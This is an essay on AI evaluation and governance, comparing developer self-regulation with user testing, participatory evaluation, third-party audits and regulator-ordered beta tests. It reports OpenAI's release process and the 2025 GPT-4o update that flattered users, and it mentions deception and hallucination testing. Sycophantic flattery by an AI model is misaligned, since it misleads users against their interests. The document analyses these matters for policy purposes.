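# User Testing and Participatory Evaluation of AI Systems as an Alternative to Developer Self-Regulation

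## Who tests an AI system before it is released

In user testing, people who resemble an AI system's intended users try it on realistic tasks while others record what happens. In participatory evaluation, users or affected people also help decide what to test, what counts as a failure, or what to do about the results. Both could replace or supplement developer self-regulation, in which the company that builds a system chooses the tests, judges the results and decides whether to release it, and no outside body can overrule its decisions.

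The largest American developers still work broadly that way. After six of them signed a safety accord at the White House in September 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. The same companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, though Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary.

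### The checks before a release

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, releases an update. OpenAI published the account in May 2025, four days after the company began withdrawing an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter people. Engineers start from a base model, train it on examples of good answers, and then have it write many more answers, which they score on correctness, safety, and whether users like them. They try out many small changes separately and merge them into one candidate, which then goes through pre-release checks.

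Offline evaluations are the most routine tests. OpenAI runs the candidate model on stored sets of prompts, without live users, and scores the answers. A public, standardised set of such prompts is called a benchmark. The sets cover mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. It named no score that would stop a launch, and the results fed into an overall judgement.

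In expert spot checks, experienced staff who design the model's behaviour talk to each candidate model, looking for faults that automated scoring might miss. OpenAI informally calls these "vibe checks", and the testers rely on taste as well as on the company's written rules for how a model should behave. In May 2025, their doubts could influence the decision but did not block a release. Some testers had felt that the April update was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the other results looked good.

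Safety evaluations had more force. OpenAI called them "blocking", meaning a model had to meet the company's safety bar before release. But the blocking tests dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. The company also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. It measured hallucination (the confident invention of facts) and deception too, but used those results more to track progress than to delay a launch.

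OpenAI also tests frontier models for catastrophic misuse, and here the rules are most explicit. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company measures a dangerous capability at every covered release only if it meets five conditions: the capability could plausibly lead to the harm, tests can measure the capability, the harm would be severe, existing tools could not already cause it, and the damage would be immediate or impossible to prevent once under way. For example, a model crosses the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may then release the model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

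A bad result on these tests can stop a release. Under the framework, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The procedure concerns disasters, so it would not cover a chatbot that gave a great many people slightly bad advice about their marriages.

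Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. OpenAI had both staff and outsiders red team frontier models and products that brought new risks, to check whether known safeguards held and whether there were new dangers. It did not necessarily red team a modest update to an existing chatbot. OpenAI wrote that it had always given the findings weight in the final decision, but it described no rule by which a particular finding would block a launch.

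Small A/B tests came last, after the safety checks. In an A/B test, a company gives the new version to a random share of users and compares their behaviour and ratings with everyone else's. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two answers people preferred when they saw them side by side, and patterns of use. Ordinary users entered the process at this point, as aggregate numbers. A thumbs-up shows that somebody liked an answer, but not what they were trying to do or whether the answer helped them. OpenAI published no minimum score that the results had to reach, but in April 2025 favourable A/B results contributed to its decision to release the update despite some testers' misgivings.

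### What has changed since May 2025

In the same post, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results looked good. It was also adding tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. It planned to offer an opt-in alpha phase "in some cases", so that volunteers could try a model and give direct feedback before launch. This would be a form of staged release, in which a company gives a system to a limited group first and widens access after reviewing the results. The alpha phase is the closest of all the changes to user testing, but OpenAI would decide when to use it.

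In October 2025 OpenAI also added emotional reliance on the chatbot and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its baseline safety tests for future models. These tests are offline and do not involve live users in the scoring. According to OpenAI's addendum on GPT-5, a language model grades the answers, and the main measure is how often the tested model avoids producing something the company's policies forbid.

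Outside specialists are involved more regularly than one would think from the May 2025 list. OpenAI sorted its work with them into independent evaluations of major risks, reviews of the company's own testing methods, and sessions in which specialists try the model on real tasks from their field. These sessions resemble user testing, except that OpenAI wants the specialists' professional opinion of what the model can do, which an ordinary user could not give.

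OpenAI broadened its rules for catastrophic risk in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower bar than the one in the Preparedness Framework, which also remains in use. OpenAI first puts each covered model through tests that it can run at scale, with score levels set in advance as warning signs. It then makes what it calls a "holistic judgment" about whether the model has crossed a threshold, using further evidence such as red teaming by human experts and slower, more expensive evaluations by third parties. If the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has reduced that risk.

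Users' role in this framework begins after release. OpenAI lists user support tickets and reports among the ways it may learn of an incident, along with automated monitoring, its employees and the press. The company expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing before release for addressing harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model to run influence campaigns.

### Self-regulation and its alternatives

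OpenAI does not fully fit the definition of developer self-regulation, because it wrote its 2026 framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. But it still runs the assessment and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework is concerned with mass casualties, so it leaves out most of what the May 2025 list covered (tone, helpfulness, flattery).

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, criticized both industry self-regulation and direct regulation by the state. They argued that deciding how much risk to accept for how much benefit is a choice about values, and that companies do not answer to voters for it. They also argued that legislators and officials seldom know enough to write good rules for AI systems. They proposed instead that governments set the outcomes they want, license private regulators, and require companies to buy the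 services of one.

A third-party audit is an examination of a system by an organisation that neither builds nor deploys it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) that such audits should be a regular part of policy. It called its own testing insufficient because it depended on the decisions of "single, private sector actors". It outlined a two-stage procedure in which companies would first run a fast, broad automated test, tuned to rarely miss a real problem even if that meant more false alarms. If that test flagged a possible problem, a slower and more thorough examination would follow, probably led by human experts.

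Anthropic expected private firms, universities and governments to carry out third-party testing, with some firms checking others much as accountants audit a company's books. It did not list users or affected people among the testers, although it presented such testing as a way to involve more of society in overseeing AI.

The US government already does a modest amount of testing through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which examines models under agreements with their developers, often before the public can use them. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported more than 40 completed evaluations in its May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that officials can see what the underlying model can do, and some of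 the work can take place in classified settings. The testing focuses on national security and does not cover everyday errors, such as a chatbot giving a pensioner a wrong answer about heating grants.

Testing by users or affected people differs from all of these in what qualifies someone to test. Auditors and government scientists qualify through their expertise, while users qualify because they have a use for the system and affected people because they have to live with its results.

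### Who tests, when, and who decides

A company that uses external testing often gives up only part of its control. Any scheme needs separate answers to three questions: who tests the system, when they do it, and who decides what happens afterward.

METR (2026), an independent research organisation, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June 2026. OpenAI gave it access to the final model, a version without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post before publication. Although an outside organisation tested the model, OpenAI kept a say over what the public could read and made the release decision alone.

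Government testers can be in a similar position. CAISI's agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so the developer chooses whether to act on what officials find. The president's June 2026 executive order on AI has not changed this because, according to the law firm Pillsbury, it creates no mandatory licensing. Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, a government would set the standard, and a private firm would do the checking and have to enforce it.

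Testing does not always fall clearly before or after release. OpenAI had issued five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so the same product went through the release process repeatedly. An A/B test falls in between, because some people already rely on the new version before its general launch. Timing also limits what a finding can change. Developers can easily drop a feature if testers object while the system is still being planned. After a successful A/B test, they must weigh any objection against good results and a launch date.

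One organization can set the standard for release, another can judge whether the system has met it, and a third can have the power to hold the system back. Company documents do not always make clear who has that last power. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the published safety frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

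These questions also distinguish user testing from participatory evaluation. In user testing, people try to get something done with the system, and somebody else has already decided what to look for in their behaviour. In participatory evaluation, they also help set the questions or the standard. They might add a task that the developer had not considered, insist that an accurate but humiliating answer counts as a failure, or vote on whether the system goes ahead. Participation therefore comes in degrees, and a group that helps write the test may still have no power over the release. Recruiting more users does not make a test participatory if the developer has already fixed all the questions.

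### Users and affected people

An affected community is a group of people whose lives a system changes, whether or not they use it. Many people are affected by AI through an organisation that has bought it. Miriam Vogel, who heads the organisation EqualAI, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms, news organisations and other companies that deploy such systems without building them.

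Suppose a welfare office buys a tool that reads applications for housing benefit and flags some for a closer check. The users are the caseworkers. The applicants never see the screen, but a flag may delay their money by three weeks, which also affects their children and landlords.

A user test of this tool would give caseworkers sample applications and record how long they took, whether they understood the flags, and how often they overrode a wrong one. The tool could do very well on this test while flagging nearly everyone with irregular wages, because the caseworkers might find it quick and clear and would have no reason to object. Asking applicants to comment on sample decisions would widen the group of testers, but the office would still choose the questions.

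The evaluation becomes participatory when applicants help define what counts as a failure. The office might count only wrong final decisions, so a correct payment that arrives three weeks late would be a success. Applicants with rent due on the first of the month would probably consider it a failure, and under their definition the tool could fail its test with the same results.

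## Arguments for testing by users and affected people, and the objections

The housing-benefit applicants had two separate claims to take part in the evaluation. They knew something the office had overlooked, and they would be harmed by a late payment. Two further arguments for wider testing concern the developer's conduct. One is that developers gain too much from a release to test thoroughly enough. The other is that releasing a system and learning from its use afterward is an experiment on people who never agreed to it. The four arguments support quite different arrangements, though people often treat them as one.

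### Incentives

A developer earns money and market position by releasing a system. If the system harms people, the developer bears some of the loss, through lawsuits, fewer customers or a damaged reputation, and other people bear the rest. Testing costs money and delays income, so a developer that counts only its own gains and losses will stop testing sooner than it would if it had to pay for all the harm.

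Suppose another round of testing costs *c* and has a probability *p* of catching a fault that would do harm worth *H* and that the developer would then fix. The test is worth running for everyone together if *pH* is greater than *c*, but for a developer that bears only a share *s* of the harm, it is worth running only if *spH* is greater than *c*. If a test has a 10% chance of catching a fault that would do $50 million of harm, it is worth up to $5 million to everyone together. A developer that bears a fifth of the harm would pay at most $1 million, so it would skip a test that cost $2 million.

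Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI self-regulation was "doomed to fail" because self-interested companies would define terms such as bias to suit themselves (*Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, 2023). He said companies readily promise to avoid practices that are not part of their business but keep quiet about the dubious tools that make them money.

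One objection is that the market already punishes careless developers. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update after about a week, once users had complained in public. But market pressure depends on customers noticing a fault and disliking it, and the update had done well in A/B tests before it got bad press. The pressure is weakest where the harm falls on people who did not buy the product. People who apply for housing benefit, for example, are not customers of the company that sold the tool, so they cannot take their business elsewhere.

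A more difficult objection is that these arguments don't give users any special role, since any competent tester with nothing to gain from the release would remove the conflict of interest. The licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark proposed would have that independence without consulting users. A private regulator of banks, for example, might build software that regularly samples the banks' transactions and audits their AI systems. Hartzog's testimony counted audits, transparency and individual choice among the "half-measures" that lawmakers should go beyond. It called for legal duties of loyalty and care, liability for harm, and outright bans on the most dangerous systems, but not for user testing.

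Users may have a stronger reason than an auditor to look for harm, because they suffer some of it. But each user bears only a small share of the harm, and a tester whom the developer recruited and paid may hold back criticism in the hope of more work. The developer may also still write the tasks and interpret the results. *Democratic Perspectives and Institutional Capture of Crowdsourced Evaluations* (sarin and Bao, 2024) found that crowdsourced evaluations presented as "democratic" mostly ask people to rate or rank a model's answers by quality. Thousands of people can do this while the company keeps full control of the process. I think the incentive argument is sound, but it is an argument for independent testing, and it supports user testing only when someone other than the developer runs it.

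### Knowledge

Whether an answer is a failure often depends on who asked for it, why, and what they did next. Users know these things and developers mostly do not, so a developer who tests alone will miss failures that users would have noticed.

Hadfield and Clark gave a reason to expect the gap to be large for AI in particular. The engineers who build a general-purpose model cannot anticipate every use of it, let alone test them all. The people who put it to a new use may know too little about its design to foresee how it could go wrong, so users cannot simply take over the testing.

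*LLMs beyond the lab* (Mollen, 2025) gives four reasons why benchmarks do not close the gap. They tend to cover capabilities that people already know about. Good results in a laboratory may not carry over to a school or a ministry. A score labelled "fairness" may measure something else, and some consequences, such as lost jobs, do not appear in a model's answers. Users can help most with judging whether laboratory results carry over. A nurse can explain how a ward uses an automatic summary, but she is no better placed than anyone else to forecast hospital employment.

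Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, is quoted in the institute's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* comparing AI evaluation to drug testing. Researchers test a drug for a specific illness, dose and type of patient, and regulators do not judge it safe across the board. She argued that evaluations of AI should likewise follow how people really use it.

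Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argued that users' reports can reveal faults that nobody had thought to look for. They drew on earlier research that distinguished users' lived experience, such as a cultural background, from their knowledge of the setting in which they use the system. One of their examples is a tool that writes up doctors' appointments. Clinicians' reports might show that it tends to make mistakes when a patient has to take medicine on a schedule. A general test of transcription accuracy could easily miss that pattern by averaging the results.

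Users' knowledge can also improve a test before anyone collects data. An abstract reprinted by The Living Library lists five parts of a quantitative evaluation that public participation can improve: equipoise, explanation, measurement, inference and interpretation. Equipoise is real uncertainty about which option is better, which makes a comparison worthwhile. The applicants' complaint about late payments belongs under measurement because it changes what the office counts.

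#### What users cannot see

Each user sees only one case. A person refused a loan gets the same letter whether the bank's algorithm is fair or turns down Black applicants twice as often as equally solvent white ones. Dai, Raji and colleagues conceded that one bad experience does not by itself show a fault in the system.

One answer is to pool individual reports of harm, and *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) sets out a statistical method for doing so. As reports arrive, an algorithm repeatedly tests whether people in some subgroup are more likely than others to suffer harm. The test is sequential, so the analyst can look at results as they come in without fixing the number of reports beforehand. A further correction accounts for testing many subgroups at once, which would otherwise turn up some apparent differences by chance. In trials on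 records of mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, the method identified subgroups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data that had first revealed them.

The method depends on how people report. If young men are 10% of the people who receive a vaccine and file 40% of the reports, they may suffer more side effects, or they may be more likely to report them. The paper therefore sets out conditions on reporting behaviour under which harm can be inferred from reports. The method also needs a steady supply of reports and someone to analyse them, so it answers the objection better for a system already in wide use than for a trial with thirty volunteers.

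Pooling users' reports does not help when the harm is an offer that they never received. If a job site shows a well-paid vacancy mostly to men, the women who did not see the advertisement have nothing to report, however many of them there are. To find the fault, someone would need the site's records or would have to compare what the site shows to matched accounts that differ only in the user's sex. Ordinary users could help run that comparison, but only after someone had suspected the problem and designed the test. The objection seems to me correct on this point.

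The objection that users lack expertise is correct about some specialised dangers. A user can see that a chatbot has answered a question about a pathogen, but it takes a microbiologist to tell whether the answer would help someone make a weapon. Confident nonsense may alarm a layperson more than a dry, accurate protocol. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology concerns help to people with basic technical training, so people without advanced expertise could take part in a study of how much the model helps them with a harmless substitute task. Experts would still have to choose the task and judge the results.

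The dispute over what laypeople can judge is about a century old. *Experimental Publics*, a paper on public red teaming of generative AI, traces it to the American writer Walter Lippmann and the philosopher John Dewey. Lippmann thought that the public are outsiders to most policy questions and cannot judge them on their merits. Dewey answered that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. The paper also distinguishes instrumental public feedback, which is used to improve a system, from deliberative feedback, in which people reason together about how it should behave.

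Dewey's reply works well for a chatbot that gives clumsy advice about debt, because the person in debt experiences the effects of the advice. It does not work for a chatbot that helps someone make a weapon, because the user may be pleased with the dangerous answer and the eventual victims have never seen the conversation. Experts have to estimate that danger, but expertise in microbiology is not enough to decide how much of it a society should accept in exchange for the benefits.

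### Standing

The argument for giving affected people a say in an AI system's release is that the release imposes risks on them and settles trade-offs about which they could reasonably disagree. An office that uses the system to decide applications may prefer faster decisions with a few more errors, while applicants may prefer the reverse. Whoever makes such a choice for other people needs some authority from them. The company releasing the system has no such authority, since the people affected did not appoint its managers and cannot dismiss them.

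This argument holds whether or not users are good at finding faults. Even if a panel of experts found every fault in the housing-benefit tool, the applicants would still have a claim to help decide whether a three-week delay was tolerable.

AI systems also affect people who do not use them. Soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, complained that OpenAI seemed not to have considered students and teachers among the people it would affect. The chatbot changed how much a take-home essay could show about a student's learning, even for teachers who had no account. In Raicu's terms, OpenAI had skipped the first step of many frameworks for ethical decisions, which is to list the people with a stake in the outcome.

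The most developed recent version comes from urban planning. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) proposed a civic "Right to AI" covering the systems that cities use to assess and redesign public space. It would let residents find out that a system is in use, take part with real power over it, and contest what it produces. The thesis also reports on a project with residents of Montréal. Over two years, 30 community organisations helped produce 634 concepts of what makes a public space good, which the project condensed into six criteria. Participants then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and Mushkani used these to adjust a model that generates pictures of streets and squares.

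Residents at a later workshop compared the adjusted model with the original. Of 2,100 judgements, 700 favoured the adjusted model, 300 favoured the original, and 1,100 were neutral. In a separate study with 28 residents, structured discussion narrowed disagreements on some criteria but did not end them. Agreement was higher on some visible features than on social qualities such as inclusivity. These were small groups in one city, judging images, but the results suggest that consulting "the community" will not give a developer one clear instruction. Mushkani advised recording the disagreement and taking it into account in governance rather than averaging it away.

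#### Which public?

Giving people a say requires deciding which people to include. Jessica Dai, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the lead author of both papers on pooled reports, took up this question after running a small conference on public feedback for AI. In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) discussed three candidates, each of which would give a developer different advice.

The first is users. Researchers can study their posts in forums such as r/ChatGPT or collect transcripts of their conversations with chatbots. This shows what people do in ordinary life, without a researcher present. But a transcript seldom shows why a user asked a question or what came of the answer. Dai also acknowledged that "ChatGPT users" is a very particular choice of public. It leaves out Raicu's teachers, unless they use ChatGPT.

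Researchers can instead recruit study participants or poll respondents, which lets them ask detailed questions and control the conditions, but in a less natural setting. Recruitment also introduces its own distortion. A typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, below the minimum wage in 30 American states, and the conference's participants were unsure how that affects who signs up. In Dai's view, polls give only a coarse picture, but it can be informative. The computer scientist Emma Pierson showed the conference polling in which AI experts and users of Claude were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A developer could therefore get a favorable or unfavorable result for the technology by choosing whom to ask.

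The remaining candidates are people who choose to report problems without being recruited. They come forward because something has happened to them, so their reports are useful for finding unexpected problems but a poor basis for estimating how common a problem is. Social media filters these reports further. Dai, Raji and colleagues noted that complaints about the flattering version of GPT-4o spread partly because the fault seemed to affect everyone and produced funny or shocking examples. Faults that affect few people and produce dull examples will not spread in the same way.

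The lack of a neutral definition of the public does not justify letting the developer decide alone, because a developer also picks a public when it chooses whose clicks to count. Defining the public is also much harder for some systems than for others. A welfare office has a list of its applicants and could invite a random sample of them to sit on a panel. For a chatbot with users in every country, no list exists of everyone it might affect, so any panel would be open to challenge. In that case, a decision by an elected body, or by a regulator that answers to one, would be easier to defend than a decision by whichever volunteers turned up. The argument from standing is therefore strongest for narrow systems with a known population, though even the welfare office could hear everyone out and change nothing.

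### Consent

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment with AI-generated posts on Reddit. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The other people in the discussions had not agreed to take part. The researchers defended the study as important enough to justify breaking the site's rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. The bioethicist Samia Hurst explained in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that study participants provide a service, so researchers must inform them of the risks, even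 low ones.

Companies do something similar, usually without the impersonation, whenever they run an A/B test. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Linnet Taylor called generative AI an extreme case of unregulated experimentation. Taylor noted that medicine acquired its checks after Nazi experiments on prisoners and the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States, while software companies got used to products in "continual beta", whose users they can watch in real time.

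Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. If nobody knows what a new technology will do to people, releasing it and learning from the results is an experiment on them.
2. An experiment on people requires their agreement.
3. Most users, and nearly all the other people affected, have not agreed.
4. So a developer should first test the system with people who have agreed, and should not treat a general release as the test.

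Some philosophers reject the first step, which is to call a new technology an experiment. Mollen cited critics who think the label makes no moral difference, and others who think the word has been stretched so far that it has lost its meaning. Mollen avoided the dispute by discussing only research that someone deliberately conducts in a real setting. An A/B test clearly fits that description. An ordinary product launch may not, although a company that justifies the launch by what it will learn has partly conceded that it is research.

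#### Van de Poel's conditions

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, has examined the second step most closely. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) put his question in everyday terms: why do we require years of trials for a new cancer drug when Steve Jobs could simply launch the iPhone?

van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, called a technology experimental if people have so little experience of operating it that they cannot readily judge its benefits and risks from that experience. A bridge of a familiar design is not experimental in this sense, but Google Glass was. Van de Poel accepted that the introduction of such a technology is a social experiment, and then argued against making individual informed consent the test of whether it is acceptable. It may be impossible to identify everyone whom the technology could affect. If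 one could identify them, a rule of individual consent would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to everybody else. And people cannot give informed consent to risks that nobody yet knows about.

An older proposal would let a representative group consent on everyone's behalf. Van de Poel found it unclear whether that group would have to be unanimous. If so, a single member again has a veto, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful that "consent" is still the right word. Instead, van de Poel sorted the rules from three codes for research on human subjects under four principles of medical ethics and adapted them to technology, which produced sixteen conditions.

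| Principle | What the conditions require |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm (1–7) | Use other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor data and risks while protecting privacy; be able and willing to change or stop the experiment; contain risks; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; do not undermine society's resilience |
| Doing good (8–9) | Have reasonable grounds to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
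| Respect for autonomy (10–13) | Inform the subjects; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let subjects influence how the experiment starts, runs and stops; let them withdraw |
| Justice (14–16) | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them further or make sure they particularly benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or compensate for it |

Conditions 10 to 13 take the place of individual consent. A legitimate public body approves the experiment, so no single person can block it. Subjects can still influence the experiment and leave it. These protections, together with the rules on justice, guard against a majority sacrificing a few people for its own convenience. Van de Poel meant each condition to hold unless a weightier moral reason overrides it, so the list is not a checklist.

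#### The case for learning through release

Developers reply that they find out what is wrong with a system by releasing it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems rather than one sudden jump to powerful AI. On this view, each release teaches the developer how to make the next system safer, gives society time to adapt, and lets people enjoy the benefits sooner, while a long delay would mean a bigger jump when the release came. If powerful AI did arrive in one sudden jump, it would make sense to treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld its GPT-2 model for fear of malicious use.

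OpenAI's earlier post *Language model safety and misuse* offers some practical evidence for this. OpenAI opened its models to outside developers in June 2020, and about two years later it reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. It said it had learned far more about safety and misuse from deployment than it could have from research alone. The company was defending its own business practice, which is a reason to discount its account somewhat, but the knowledge argument gives independent reasons to believe it. If developers cannot foresee every use, they will learn something from real use that they could not have learned beforehand.

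Van de Poel agreed with much of this. The framework starts from a dilemma named after David Collingridge: while a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know its effects, and by the time they know them, it is often too entrenched to change. In response, Van de Poel also proposed introducing technology gradually and watching what happens. The disagreement is over who may authorise each step and who may leave. OpenAI was able and willing to withdraw the flattering update, as condition 3 requires. It says that societies will have to decide democratically about the trade-offs, and it invites public comment on its rules for how models should behave. But its account of gradual deployment does not give any outside body the power to approve a release, which condition 11 requires.

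People may also be unable to withdraw from a trial. A customer can close a chatbot, but Mollen asked how anyone could opt out of a system being tested at their workplace or in a government office. Mollen also doubted that early use always leads to improvements. A manufacturer can redesign a toaster to remove a particular danger, but fixing a language model is less straightforward. A school that has only paid for access to a model can stop using it but cannot change it. When a company runs the trial, it decides what to study and may keep the findings to itself, while other people bear part of the risk.

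The two sides are closer in practice than they sound. OpenAI writes that if risks became unacceptable, it might test models in controlled settings or limit them to trusted users. A staged release to informed volunteers is a form of gradual deployment, and it addresses much of the objection about consent.

#### Risks to the testers

Testing before release exposes fewer people to danger, and they know about it and have someone watching who can step in. A person in distress who volunteers to try a counselling chatbot can still receive the same terrible advice as a paying customer. But volunteers can consent only for themselves. If caseworkers volunteer to try the housing-benefit tool on live applications, the applicants run most of the risk.

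*Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025) turns van de Poel's conditions into a procedure for schools. Researchers would first explore possible effects with the people concerned, then test a prototype on a small scale in a controlled environment, and only then run field experiments. Participants would give informed consent and could withdraw, and vulnerable participants would get extra protection. The paper recommends this sequence for the three lowest levels on a six-level scale of automation, and would make it compulsory for the three highest, where the teacher hands over some oversight to the software.

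According to Mollen, the EU's AI Act already sets similar rules for testing high-risk systems in real conditions outside a regulatory sandbox (a supervised scheme for trying out new products). It requires informed consent, additional protection for vulnerable groups and a registered testing plan. These rules do not apply everywhere, and Mollen warned that developers may take their trials to places with little oversight, or to people who know too little about the risks to refuse.

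### What each argument would establish

If the argument from incentives succeeds, it shows that someone who does not profit from the release should run the test and judge the results. That person could be an accountant rather than a user or someone affected by the system. The argument from knowledge supports including testers from each setting where the system will operate, but a developer could in principle recruit them itself. It implies that the developer should consider what these testers report, but not that they should have power over the release.

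The argument from standing supports giving affected people a vote on the system, either directly or through a body that answers to them. They would keep this vote even if they had never found a fault, but a majority who wanted the system could outvote them.

Of the four arguments, only consent supports a veto, and van de Poel's objections narrow it. Each person could refuse to take part or leave later, and a legitimate public body could stop the whole experiment, but one unwilling person could not stop it for everyone else. Honouring even this narrower veto takes staff time, because an applicant who refuses the housing-benefit tool needs a caseworker to read the application by hand.

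## What a small test before release can detect

A developer that bears only part of the harm from its system will test it less than everyone else would like. Economists have modeled a regulator who can order a limited trial, to work out how many people should try the system first and what should happen afterward. Their answer depends on how much a limited trial can reveal, which usability researchers and computer scientists have studied separately.

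### A model of beta testing

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that has built an AI system and can sell it over two periods, the short run and the long run. Buyers benefit from the system, but each additional user does some harm to everyone, for example by helping to polarise public opinion. Nobody knows in advance how large the harm is. In the first period, the developer can sell to everybody or run a beta test, selling only to a limited group. In the second period, after seeing what happened, it either sells to everybody or withdraws the system.

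Suppose a town has 1,000 residents. The system is worth $100 to each user, and the best estimate is that each additional user will cost every resident 50 cents. Each additional user therefore adds $100 of benefit and about $500 of harm. Even if the developer is harmed like any other resident, it loses only 50 cents per user and can charge up to $100, so it sells to everybody immediately.

The estimate of 50 cents may be an average of very different possibilities, such as an 80% chance that the true figure is 5 cents and a 20% chance that it is $2.30. At 5 cents, each user does about $50 of harm and the town is better off with the system, but at $2.30 the town is much better off without it. A test that could distinguish these cases would be valuable to the town, but the developer would keep selling the system in either case.

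In general, let *u* be the benefit to a user, *h* the expected harm that one more user does to each person, and *N* the population. A developer that suffers the same harm as everyone else tests only if *h* is greater than *u*. Society counts the harm to all *N* people and to the developer, so it wants a test whenever (*N* + 1)*h* is greater than *u*. When *h* is between *u*/(*N* + 1) and *u*, which are about 10 cents and $100 in the town, the developer releases a system that society would test first. A developer that escapes the harm never tests a system that people would pay for. The gap widens if the developer is more optimistic than the public, or if users overlook harm to themselves and pay more than the system is worth to them.

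### Why taxes and approval fall short

The standard economic remedy is for the regulator to charge the developer for harm after it happens. In the economic model, this leads the developer to make the right choices if both sides agree about the risks. But a developer that thinks its system is harmless expects to pay almost nothing, so it releases the system anyway. Limited liability adds to the problem, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

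The regulator could instead charge in advance for the harm it expects. To lead developers to the right decisions, the charge would have to be higher for optimistic developers, who underrate the harm. But the regulator cannot see what developers believe, and they all have a reason to feign pessimism so that they pay less. A single tax rate for all developers can still produce the right decision in the second period, when the regulator either taxes nothing or takes all the revenue, but in the first period it gets the size of the test right only on average. Guerreiro and colleagues found a tax that would work, but it confiscates the revenue of any developer that departs from the regulator's plan, so it is effectively an order to follow that plan.

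Approval before release has a different weakness. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) also let the developer choose how novel a system to build. A more novel system is more useful, but it costs more to develop and its harms are harder to predict. If the regulator only approves or rejects the finished system, the developer still has an incentive to build something too risky. In their September 2024 revision, Guerreiro and colleagues found that combining compulsory testing with approval might not remove this incentive. The regulator could threaten to reject every system that was too novel. But once a developer had spent the money and built a system that did more good than harm, the regulator would do better to approve it, and developers would know that.

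However, society sometimes benefits from more novelty than the developer would choose. In one numerical example from the 2024 revision, the developer chooses a novelty level of 0.6 and releases the system to everybody. A benevolent planner who had to release without a test would choose only 0.16, but one who could test first would choose 10.7. A system that novel has a 10% chance of being harmless, and the planner can accept that risk because it will withdraw the system in the other 90% of cases.

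By March 2025, Guerreiro and colleagues had removed the choice of how novel to make a system from their model and started from a system that already exists. Their strongest conclusion, that testing followed by a decision achieves the best possible outcome, comes from this simpler model. It therefore applies to what a regulator should do with a finished system, but does not show that the same rule would lead developers to build the right systems.

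### How the two-stage rule works

In the 2026 version, the regulator first compares the benefit of the system with its own estimate of the total harm. If the benefit is larger, the regulator allows a full release. Otherwise, the developer may sell only to a limited number of testers. After the test, the regulator repeats the comparison with the new information and either permits sale to everybody or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator does not need to know the developer's beliefs, because it sets a maximum number of users and every developer in the model would like to sell to at least that many.

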